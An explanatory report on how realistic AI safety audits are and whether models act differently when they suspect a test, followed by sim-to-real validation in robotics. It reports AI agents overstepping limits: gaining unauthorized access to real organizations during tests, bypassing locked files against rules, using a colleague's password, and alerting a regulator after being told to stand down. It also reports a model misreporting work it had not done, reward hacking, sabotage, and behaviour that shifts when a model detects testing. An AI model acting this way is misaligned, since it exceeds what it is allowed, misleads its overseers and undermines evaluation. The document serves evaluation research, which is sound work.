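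Even a large and successful exercise would cover only the situations the experts saw. A billion real conversations will include some far too complicated for anyone to have faked, and a few thousand sessions can't show how obviously real the most obvious of them would be. The proposal offers evidence by analogy for models of limited ability. It doesn't refute the safe-to-dangerous argument, and its proponents don't present it as proof that a model will behave well.

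### Tests connected to the real world by mistake

In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At first it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had considerable evidence that the internet was real, and that their reasoning was biased towards explaining that evidence away. One model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Anthropic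 admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. The same caution applies to any measure of realism that relies on a model's statements about whether it is in a test.

Anthropic suspects that training contributed to the problem. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. If so, even a perfectly realistic test might not convince a model that it is in the real world, because the model might mistake the real world for a test too.

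In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out new rules for such exercises. The exercises run without internet access by default, and testers check the isolation before each evaluation. A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope. Testers should also tell the model not to use the internet. Previously, they might have told it that it had no access. An instruction still applies if the isolation fails, whereas a false statement about the environment may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

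Most of these measures make a test safer but less like deployment, where many agents do use the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it instead tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they are capable of. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI found that the attempts failed and, as far as it knew, caused no harm (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). In October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

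These incidents are hard to turn into a forecast. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four already known, a rate of about one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because that search included far more transcripts from ordinary conditions. Neither rate predicts how often a deployed agent will have both an open internet connection and a task it can't complete.

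To study the behaviour further, Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation with a fake internet. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. The auditing software was trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised all three rates. The newer models also took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. A direct check would require giving the newer models the same impossible tasks on the real internet, where they could reach real organizations.

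## Does a more realistic test give a different result?

A more realistic audit does not always give a different result. When Kissane and colleagues gave their auditor real software projects, their reward-hacking audits became much harder to recognize as audits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked about as often as before. In September 2026, by contrast, Ahlqvist and colleagues found more misbehaviour in three models and less in a fourth when they used more realistic audits.

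### Letting a model criticize its own test

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used Petri, but added *critique refinement*, which uses extra computing power on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts an action, a copy of the tested model explains what makes it look like part of a test, and the auditor rewrites it. Another copy of that model then picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts each turn, put each through two rounds of criticism, and used the winner of a knockout contest between the results.

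The tested model is a sensible critic because the test has to look realistic to that model. But this also gives the model some influence over its own audit. It could steer the auditor towards harmless situations in order to pass, although Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

Their second technique is for coding agents. A coding agent runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives the model its standing instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Souly and colleagues had imitated Claude Code's harness. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead ran each model inside a real harness (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI) and intercepted the traffic between it and the model, so the auditor could still control what the model saw. They call this DISH, for Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness.

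They tried critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and the real harness on 24 coding scenarios, half of which were rewordings of the other half. These were the realism win rates, with each model judging its own audits:

| Model | Standard audit | With critique refinement | Standard coding audit | In the real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
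| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

If the judge guessed whenever it did not recognize a test, critique refinement cut the share of tests recognized from 80% to 48% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 96% to 86% for Opus 4.8. The gains from the harness were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both techniques together gave every model its highest win rate on the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%, compared with 50% for parity.

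Longer audits that used a similar amount of computing power improved realism less than critique refinement did. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the standard auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches. Its most realistic attempts on Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. But the longer audits were better at provoking misbehaviour, so a tester who doubts that current models behave better when they detect a test might still prefer them.

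Many of the coding scenarios were dramatic, with chances to sabotage a competitor or escape from the company's servers. To find out how much of the remaining gap came from the surroundings, Ahlqvist and colleagues took 50 real Claude Code sessions, gave the auditor only the user's first message from each, and had it re-create the rest. The judge compared each re-creation with the original. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, and the harness raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of the four models. With either technique alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and using both did not reliably help. Souly and colleagues had found that most earlier models could not identify simulated sessions of ordinary work, so newer models may be better at noticing flaws in the surroundings.

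### Similar audits, opposite results

Two judge models scored every transcript for concerning behaviour. With critique refinement, the scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. On a subset of 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's average rose from 0.23 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ahlqvist and colleagues studied the first two models and GPT-5.5 more closely and found that the audits had changed in much the same way for all three. The simulated users stated harmful aims less openly, applied less pressure and built up to their requests more slowly. The audits also ran longer, and the share of GPT-5.5's audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%. The models responded differently to these changes.

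In one scenario, the model monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the standard audit, GPT-5.5 found that the station was reporting false figures and sent an alert. It refused the superintendent's order to cancel the alert but obeyed the regional director's order to stand down. But it sent a second alert when it learned that a false report was due to go out within an hour. In the realistic version, the station had not exceeded any limit, the manager could be reached and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised one authorized alert and left the reporting decision to management. Its score improved, but it never faced the situation that had led it to send the second alert in the standard audit.

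In Sonnet 4.6's realistic audit, the same scenario did reach a crisis. Emissions exceeded the threshold, no manager could be reached, and Sonnet 4.6 alerted the regulator. The two models faced different tests, because each model's criticism had shaped its own audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues point out that this pair of audits cannot show what GPT-5.5 would have done in Sonnet 4.6's position.

Sonnet 4.6's score rose mostly because it went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. In another scenario, the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. When this was explicit in the instructions, every model refused. In the realistic version, the instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop, and the customer wanted sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then recognized its mistake a turn later.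 GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

Opus 4.8 misreported its own work more often. In one case it told a director that it had sent a notice to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. The standard audits of the same scenarios were too short and had too few tools for this to happen.

Critique refinement also made audits drift from their purpose, since a harmful request is often the least realistic part of a conversation. The drift was greatest in GPT-5.5's audits, whose score for following the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out why, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, using ten scenarios. The audits kept to the intended scenario only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. The scenario's specific goal appeared in 49% of Opus 4.8's criticisms, compared with only about 9% of GPT-5.5's.

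This drift does not explain the main results, because the gains in realism persisted in scenarios where the audit followed its instructions. In those scenarios, GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, almost the same as its overall fall of 0.43. But an audit can follow its instructions and still omit the decisive event, as the power station audit did, so this check cannot rule out such omissions.

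### Fewer nudges to misbehave

Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found a much larger drop when they measured sabotage with Gram, a framework similar to Petri for auditing agents built on Google's Gemini models. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, making the environments more realistic and giving the models fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero.

The drop in sabotage suggests that at least some of the earlier sabotage was a response to the nudges or to the artificial setting, but it doesn't show which, because both changed. If the models had been hiding an inclination to sabotage because they suspected a test, more realistic environments should have revealed more sabotage.

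Other experiments confirm that nudges can have a large effect. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), agents misbehaved in 70.3% of cases when their instructions stated the goal explicitly and in 44.2% when the goal was only implied. A nudge to the auditor can also change the task. Souly and colleagues told their auditor to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless project to improve a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. The tested models sometimes refused to help with the altered project. Souly and colleagues therefore removed the instruction from some tests.

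But removing nudges does not always make a test more accurate. Real managers set aggressive targets and real customers plead, so an audit without such pressure could understate how often a deployed model misbehaves. To choose the right amount of pressure, a tester needs to know how often it occurs in deployment.

### Continuing a real session

An auditor has less to fake when a test starts from a real conversation. In May 2026 Ivanov and Africa introduced LURE, which replays a recorded session between a real user and an agent and adds one test request at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that these tests are nearly as realistic as genuine conversations. But a single request can't test behaviour that emerges only over several exchanges.

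Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 coding sessions from a public collection and had a language model choose a natural place to cut each one. The auditor then continued the session in the user's style for up to three exchanges, steering towards one of three situations. In the first, the user only asks questions, and the test is whether the agent starts changing files. In the second, the agent's password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. In the third, the file the agent needs to edit is locked. With three models, this made 900 audits.

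In a sample of 90 audits, the continuations had a win rate of 42% against a set of other real sessions, and the real sessions they came from had 43% against the same set. Audits that the auditor built from scratch, with the same situations and Gram's instruction to observe instead of provoke, had a win rate of only 29%. No model said outright that it was being tested in any of the 900 audits. In five, the model expressed some doubt, a similar rate to the one in 100 among the untouched sessions.

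These figures are much better than those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, but the comparison favors the continuations. Most of each transcript was real, so the judge had only a few invented exchanges to criticize. The judge was also DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that may be worse at spotting tests than the models under audit. The 90 audits came from only ten sessions. Claude had also written the agent's side of every session, and none of the three tested models was a Claude, so a model might notice the difference without either measure recording it.

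Lim and Neo used the from-scratch audits to check realism, so their experiment doesn't show whether starting from a real session changes how often models misbehave. It does show how much one detail of the task can matter. In the locked-file situation, the models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of every 100 audits. An agent could reasonably take the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the same audits with an explicit project rule against editing or unlocking locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the lock completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits.

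The situation with the colleague's password had the opposite problem. The models used the password in only 1 to 6 of every 100 audits. Lim and Neo found that in some audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the password, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean the models showed restraint.

### The same output from different evidence

Driving simulators provide a useful comparison because the network that interprets the camera images has no awareness of being tested, so that cannot be the reason if a more realistic image changes its output. Researchers can also hold the task fixed by making a simulated copy of each real scene.

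In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks relied on the same evidence in real and simulated images. They used 2,126 pairs of images, each pair showing the same street from the same position, and tested networks for choosing a steering angle, finding the drivable part of the road and finding lane lines. A network might steer left in the real image because of a pedestrian and in the simulated one because of a road sign. Comparing outputs would miss this difference, and the simulator could give a false result if the sign and the pedestrian were in different places.

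Their measure, *Decisive Feature Fidelity* (DFF), starts by searching for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's output. The pixels that have to change form a map of the decisive evidence. The researchers shrink the maps for the real and simulated images to grids of 16 by 16 cells and average the squared differences between them:

DFF = (1/256) Σ (*m*<sub>r</sub> − *m*<sub>s</sub>)²

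where *m*<sub>r</sub> and *m*<sub>s</sub> are the values of the same cell in the real and simulated maps. Despite the name, a lower DFF means a better match.

Pixel-level likeness was a poor guide to how the networks would behave. Its correlation with agreement between the outputs was between −0.21 and 0.21 for all three networks. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) had explained why. If a network gives nearly the same output for every image within some distance of the real one, a simulated image inside that distance is safe to use. But a small visual difference can change the output of a less robust network, even if the image looks photorealistic to a person.

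Agreement between outputs also predicted DFF poorly, with correlations no stronger than 0.21. In one pair of images, the researchers adjusted the simulated image to make the drivable-area network's outputs agree better. The disagreement fell by 74%, but DFF rose by 16%, which means the network produced more similar outputs from less similar evidence.

Their follow-up, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), included a test of the measure. The researchers trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. DFF from the original was 2.1 times as large for the copy that read the patch, so the measure detected a difference that did not show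 in the outputs.

In the follow-up, Safaei and colleagues used a second method to find the decisive evidence. Its results agreed well with the first method's for drivable areas (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). In the earlier work, tuning the image generator to reduce DFF had improved the match on new scenes, but the improvement disappeared when they tuned it differently and used a stricter comparison. DFF is therefore better for finding suspicious cases than for ranking simulators.

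A more realistic test can give the same result even when the system reaches it for a different reason. An agent might refuse a harmful request in a crude audit because it recognizes the test, and in a realistic audit because it recognizes the harm. The refusal rate would be the same, but only the second reason would lead the agent to refuse in deployment.

### Awareness, a different task or a missing trigger

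When a more realistic audit does give a different result, the model may have stopped suspecting a test, the auditor may have given it a different task, or the event that used to provoke it may be missing. Missing triggers are easy to overlook because the measured rate of misbehaviour is a product:

measured rate = (share of runs with an opportunity) × (share of those in which the model takes it)

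Suppose customers in a crude mock shop demand a refund they are not owed in 90 of 100 conversations, and the agent gives in to 20% of these demands, making 18 wrong refunds. In a more realistic shop, customers make the demand in only 45 of 100 conversations. If the agent still gives in to 20%, it makes nine wrong refunds and looks twice as safe, although it has not changed. If it also becomes less suspicious and gives in to 40%, it makes 18 wrong refunds again, and realism appears to make no difference.

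The audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that missing triggers explain the difference for GPT-5.5, and that different tasks explain it for the Claude models, which were given subtler requests and longer jobs. Awareness of being tested may have contributed, but their experiment can't isolate its effect.

More direct evidence for awareness comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

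But such an intervention may also weaken a model's caution directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified 5,000 neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it might be in a test, and held them at their usual level. The models almost stopped mentioning tests. One of them, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test anyway. The missing remarks about testing explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from changing a part of the same neurons' output that promotes refusal.

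To separate the three explanations, a tester could write the power station conversation once, up to the decisive moment, and replay it to every model while independently varying three things: whether the order to stand down and the imminent false report are present, how openly the documents state the wrongdoing, and whether the model believes it is in a test. With 100 runs of each of the eight resulting versions, every comparison would be between two groups of 400 runs, enough to distinguish a 10% rate of drastic action from a 20% rate with confidence.

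If GPT-5.5 sent its second alert whenever the order and the false report were present, no matter how realistic the rest of the test was, their absence would explain its better score. If its behaviour changed with its belief about whether it was being tested, while all the facts about the power station stayed the same, awareness would be the cause. Testing every combination of the three factors matters because they may interact. For example, a model's suspicion that it is being tested might make no difference until someone gives it a reason to act.

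Belief is the hardest of the three to control. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told they were in deployment still judged that they were in a test 15–55% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that telling a model "this is not an evaluation" worked much better than telling it that it was deployed, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. A tester would have to check that the belief had changed, and the model's own remarks are not enough to show this. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently in test-like settings. When they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, some of the difference in its code remained.

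The versions must also contain the same request. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends checking that paired prompts have the same meaning, and running harmless tasks alongside them to see whether the wording alone changes the score. If the tester replays a fixed conversation, a model may detect that it didn't write its earlier replies. The tester could instead let each model write its own replies up to the decisive moment, but the models would then reach that moment with different histories.

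## Is it enough to rank systems correctly?

A test in a mock shop can show the manager which of two agents is better, even if its estimates of how many refunds each will mishandle are badly wrong. But to decide whether an agent is safe to use at all, the manager needs an accurate estimate of how many refunds it will mishandle, because even the better agent may cost the shop too much.

The best data on this question come from robotics, because researchers can run the same controller on the same task in a simulator and on a real arm. The controller, called a *policy*, is usually a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, point out that real tests are slow and hard to control, so it is difficult to compare policies fairly or to pick the best of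 several saved versions of one policy. For either task, a simulator would only need to rank the policies or versions correctly.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the *performance gap* as the difference between one policy's results in simulation and in reality. This gap describes a single policy, so a tester who wants to rank policies needs measures that compare several.

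### Correlation and rank violations

The usual measure is the *sim-to-real correlation*. If policy *i* scores *s*<sub>i</sub> in simulation and *r*<sub>i</sub> in reality, and *s̄* and *r̄* are the averages over all the policies, the correlation is

*C* = Σ(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*) / √(Σ(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)² × Σ(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*)²)

Pearson's correlation coefficient equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

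A rank correlation treats all swaps of neighbouring policies alike, although confusing two nearly equal policies does much less harm than confusing a good one with a bad one. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) takes this into account. For *N* policies, it is

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> |*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>| × [(*s*<sub>i</sub> < *s*<sub>j</sub>) ≠ (*r*<sub>i</sub> < *r*<sub>j</sub>)]

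The square bracket is 1 if policy *i* is worse than policy *j* in simulation but not in reality, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the tester finds the largest real performance difference between it and any policy that the simulation ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. A value of 0 means there were no such ranking errors.

Suppose three policies have these success rates:

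| Policy | Reality | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The correlation is high, at about 0.87, but the simulation ranks B ahead of A when A is actually better by 0.2. A tester who trusted the simulation would therefore pick the second-best policy. The worst rank violation is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. The simulated levels are also too low for all three policies, and C's symmetric multiplicative error is 3×.

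The correlation is high mainly because the comparison includes C. With only A and B, it would have been −1. Adding an obviously weak policy to a comparison is an easy way to make a simulator look better at ranking than it is.

MMRV can be diluted too, because it averages over every policy, including those nobody would choose. If the tester added seven weak policies that the simulation ranked correctly, the MMRV would fall to 0.04, but the simulation would still rank B first. Someone who only wants to pick the best policy should also report how much real performance is lost by choosing the simulation's top-ranked policy. Here that loss is 0.2, with or without the extra policies.

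Correlation and MMRV can both miss errors in the success rates when a simulator ranks the policies correctly. A simulator that halved every policy's real success rate would still have a perfect correlation of 1 and a perfect MMRV of 0.

Researchers have used these measures for only a few years. In 2020, Kadian and colleagues used paired runs to test whether evaluation in simulation predicts real-world performance. MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks that Li, Hsu and colleagues published in 2024.

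### High correlations, few policies

Results from many recent simulators correlate very highly with real-world results. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and compared policies' success at picking up objects there with their results on 752 real picking tasks. The correlation was 0.96. The real results came from RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test the same policies on their own robots. The simulated scenes were not copies of those laboratories, so a simulator can apparently rank policies well without reproducing the real test sites.

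Other simulators replace physics equations with a *world model*, a neural network trained on video that generates what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) replayed RoboArena's tests inside a world model and had a language model score the results. The correlation with RoboArena's real leaderboard was 0.989 across eight policies.

Few studies in this field compare as many as eight policies. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a robot's surroundings in simulation, reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but for only three policies. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turned videos of real tables into simulations and found an average correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks. It compared five policies on four of the tasks and three on the other three, with 25 attempts per policy at each task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and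 colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people test programs that control robots, reports that a system called RobotArena ∞ exactly matched the ranking from 8,749 human judgements of policies in simulation. The check against real robots covered one task and three policies.

With three policies, a simulator that ordered them at random would get the order exactly right one time in six. If its scores were random numbers from a bell curve, their correlation with the real scores would exceed 0.9 about one time in seven. With five policies, this would happen only about 2% of the time, but a correlation of 0.9 would still be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99, by the standard approximation. For RoboWorld's eight policies, the range is about 0.94 to 0.998, which is much more convincing. This range assumes that the eight are a random sample of the policies people will want to test,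 but many of them are versions of the same few models.

Some researchers get more data points by pooling tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, calculates one correlation over 16 combinations of training method and task. But a simulator can achieve a high correlation just by getting the difficulty of the tasks right. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of real attempts at an easy task and 30% at a hard one, and policy B in 80% and 20%. If the simulator swaps the two policies' scores on both tasks, it ranks the wrong policy first on both, yet the correlation over the four pairs of real and simulated scores is 0.95. H2RBench avoids this problem in its MMRV by calculating it separately for each task and then averaging.

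A correlation can also describe a single policy under different conditions. Google's Gemini Robotics team tested its policies in a world model based on Veo, a video generator. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for the strongest policy across several kinds of unfamiliar conditions. A developer could therefore use the world model to find which conditions would hurt that policy most, but this correlation doesn't show how well the world model would rank two policies. The world model underestimated how often the policies succeeded.

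In *X2Real* (2026), one policy's simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.84 across tasks, which the researchers consider adequate for evaluating a real robot. But the policy placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. In simulation, a failed attempt could leave the glasses' legs folded, and the policy could not recover from that. A tester who knew only the overall correlation would not have known that the simulation was so inaccurate for this task.

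### What improves the ranking

A simulator's correlation with real results can vary widely depending on how testers use it. In its developers' tests, PolaRiS, a system that rebuilds real scenes from video, correlated much more strongly with real results than earlier simulated benchmarks did. Ranawaka and colleagues, who were comparing PolaRiS with their own product, found an average correlation of only about 0.31 on their tasks. On one task, every policy failed every simulated attempt, so there was no correlation to calculate. PolaRiS's developers recommend first giving each policy a little extra training on simulated data, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step to test the policies as they were.

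In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested the effect of this extra training directly. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is the kind of neural network described above.) The researchers compared five policies on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. They varied the lighting and image quality, the layout of the table, the wording of the instruction, and the objects. The averages over these kinds of change were:

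| Simulator | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after extra training | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.015 |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the lighting and image quality changed. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects, so its averages cover three kinds of change instead of four.

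The extra training was light, and ten demonstrations per task gave the best match overall. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it became worse than untuned REALM at showing which changes hurt each policy most. The researchers think the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks and stopped responding to changes, such as new wording, that would affect them in reality. The training improved the ranking even though it lowered some policies' scores on some simulated tasks.

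The study also contains evidence that the ranking of policies can be more stable than their success rates. When the researchers replaced the banana in one simulated task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber, the success rates changed but the ranking did not. They conclude that the simulator's realism matters more to the ranking than the choice of object does, although this test covered only one task in one simulator.

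But Kim and colleagues found that the gap between two policies depended on how the instructions were phrased. With the phrasing most common in the policies' training data, the older policy, π<sub>0</sub>, came within 1% of its successor, π<sub>0.5</sub>, at picking up objects. With other phrasings, the difference was 14%. A tester who used one phrasing in simulation and another in reality could therefore get a misleading ranking even if the simulated physics were perfect.

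For someone who only wants the best policy, the June study's results are less impressive than the correlations suggest. Before the extra training, REALM and VLA-Arena each ranked the policy that performed best in the real world first for three of the four kinds of change. But that policy was π<sub>0.5</sub> in all three cases, so a tester who always chose π<sub>0.5</sub> without running any simulation would have done as well.

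### The real ranking can be wrong too

Part of the disagreement between a simulator and reality comes from errors in the real tests. In the June study, each policy's real success rate under each kind of change is based on about 45 attempts. If two policies truly succeed 55% and 45% of the time, the worse one will score higher in about one comparison in seven. A perfect simulator would then appear to rank them wrongly.

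More real attempts reduce this problem but don't remove every source of variation. Li and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then failed all eight when researchers reran it from the same starting conditions after someone had reorganized the laboratory. They also report, with 90% confidence from a statistical method called AnyRank, that two ways of calculating RoboArena's rankings put a pair of policies in the wrong order. If so, a simulator that matched either ranking exactly would also put that pair in the wrong order.

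### The right order at the wrong level

On Ranawaka and colleagues' three hardest tasks, the simulation made almost no ranking errors, but its success rates were far too low. When the task was to put a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl, π<sub>0</sub> succeeded in all 25 real attempts but only 34% of simulated ones. When it had to open a drawer, put a marker inside and close the drawer, it succeeded in 48% of real attempts and 4% of simulated ones, a 12-fold difference, even though the correlation across policies was 0.915 and the MMRV was 0.

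Long tasks make such errors worse because the robot has to get every step right. If a simulated drawer is a little too hard to open, a policy that fails to open it is never tested on handling the marker. Ranawaka and colleagues therefore also started the simulation with the drawer already open. π<sub>0</sub>'s simulated success rate rose to 52%, close to its real rate of 48% for the whole task, but the comparison was now unequal because the real robot still had to open the drawer.

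In DREAM, simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case, so a fixed correction of ten points would have made those forecasts fairly accurate. The exception was a weak policy whose simulated and real scores were the same, and the correction would have made its forecast worse.

A fixed correction fails badly when the new policy differs from those used to calculate it. Ranawaka and colleagues trained versions of π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub> on demonstrations from the simulator, from the real robot, or from both. These were their success rates at storing the marker:

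| Policy | Training data | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0</sub> | simulated | 16% | 4% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | real | 4% | 48% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | both | 40% | 80% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | simulated | 60% | 20% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | real | 20% | 60% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | both | 60% | 92% |

The correlation of 0.915 came from three policies trained on real demonstrations. Across all six policies in the table, it is only about 0.31. The version of π<sub>0.5</sub> trained on simulated data does far better in simulation than the version trained on real data, but worse in the real world.

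The three policies behind the higher correlation did 32 to 44 points better in reality than in simulation. If a tester added the average difference, about 39 points, to the simulated score of the π<sub>0.5</sub> policy trained only on simulated data, they would forecast a success rate of 99%, but its real rate was 20%. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a likely reason. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which raises its simulated score but doesn't help on a real robot.

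This result also weakens the best argument for relying on rankings in safety decisions. Suppose the manager already uses an agent whose record is acceptable. The manager could run it in the mock shop alongside a new one and accept the new agent only if it does better. Because the old agent is known to be acceptable, the manager would need only the order. This method is sensible if the two agents are similar. But if the new agent trained in mock shops and the old one learned from real customers, even the order in the mock shop may be wrong.

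A simulation can contribute to safety without predicting failure rates accurately, because it can reveal failures that nobody had thought of. Google's team searched for unsafe behaviour in its world model and then reproduced what it found on a real robot. The world model only had to identify behaviour to test on the robot, and it could not establish how often that behaviour would occur.

### Correcting the level with paired trials

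A few real trials can correct the level if the tester pairs them with simulated ones. SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, combines many simulated attempts with a small number that the robot makes both in simulation and in reality. The basic calculation is

estimated real rate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 52% of 1,000 simulated attempts, each from a different starting position. The tester runs 50 of those positions on the real robot, where the policy succeeds 70% of the time. In simulation, it succeeded from 56% of the same 50 positions. The simulated success rate is therefore 14 points too low on those positions, and the corrected overall estimate is 52 + 14, or 66%. This is lower than the 70% in the real trials because the 50 positions appear, from the simulated results, to be slightly easier than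 average.

The correction helps only if the policy tends to fail from the same positions in simulation as in reality. The differences within the pairs then vary little, so a few pairs are enough to measure them. If simulated failures are unrelated to real ones, the simulated results give no information about whether the 50 positions were easy.

Statisticians call a more flexible version of this idea *control variates*, and a 2025 method called Sim2Val applies it to robots and self-driving cars. It gives the simulated results a weight that depends on how well they match the real ones. If *c* is the correlation within the pairs and there are so many simulated attempts that their own sampling error is negligible, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate to

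(1 − *c*²) × (variance using only the real trials)

For 50 pairs and a real success rate of 70%, the formula gives:

| Correlation within pairs | 95% margin of error | Real trials needed without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±13 points | 50 |
| 0.3 | ±12 points | 55 |
| 0.6 | ±10 points | 78 |
| 0.9 | ±6 points | 263 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand simulated attempts are worth about five real ones. Giving the simulated results full weight, as the simpler calculation does, would make the estimate less precise than using the real trials alone. When simulated and real results vary equally, this happens at any correlation below 0.5. Li and colleagues report that adding simulated attempts did not improve precision in SureSim's low-correlation experiment.

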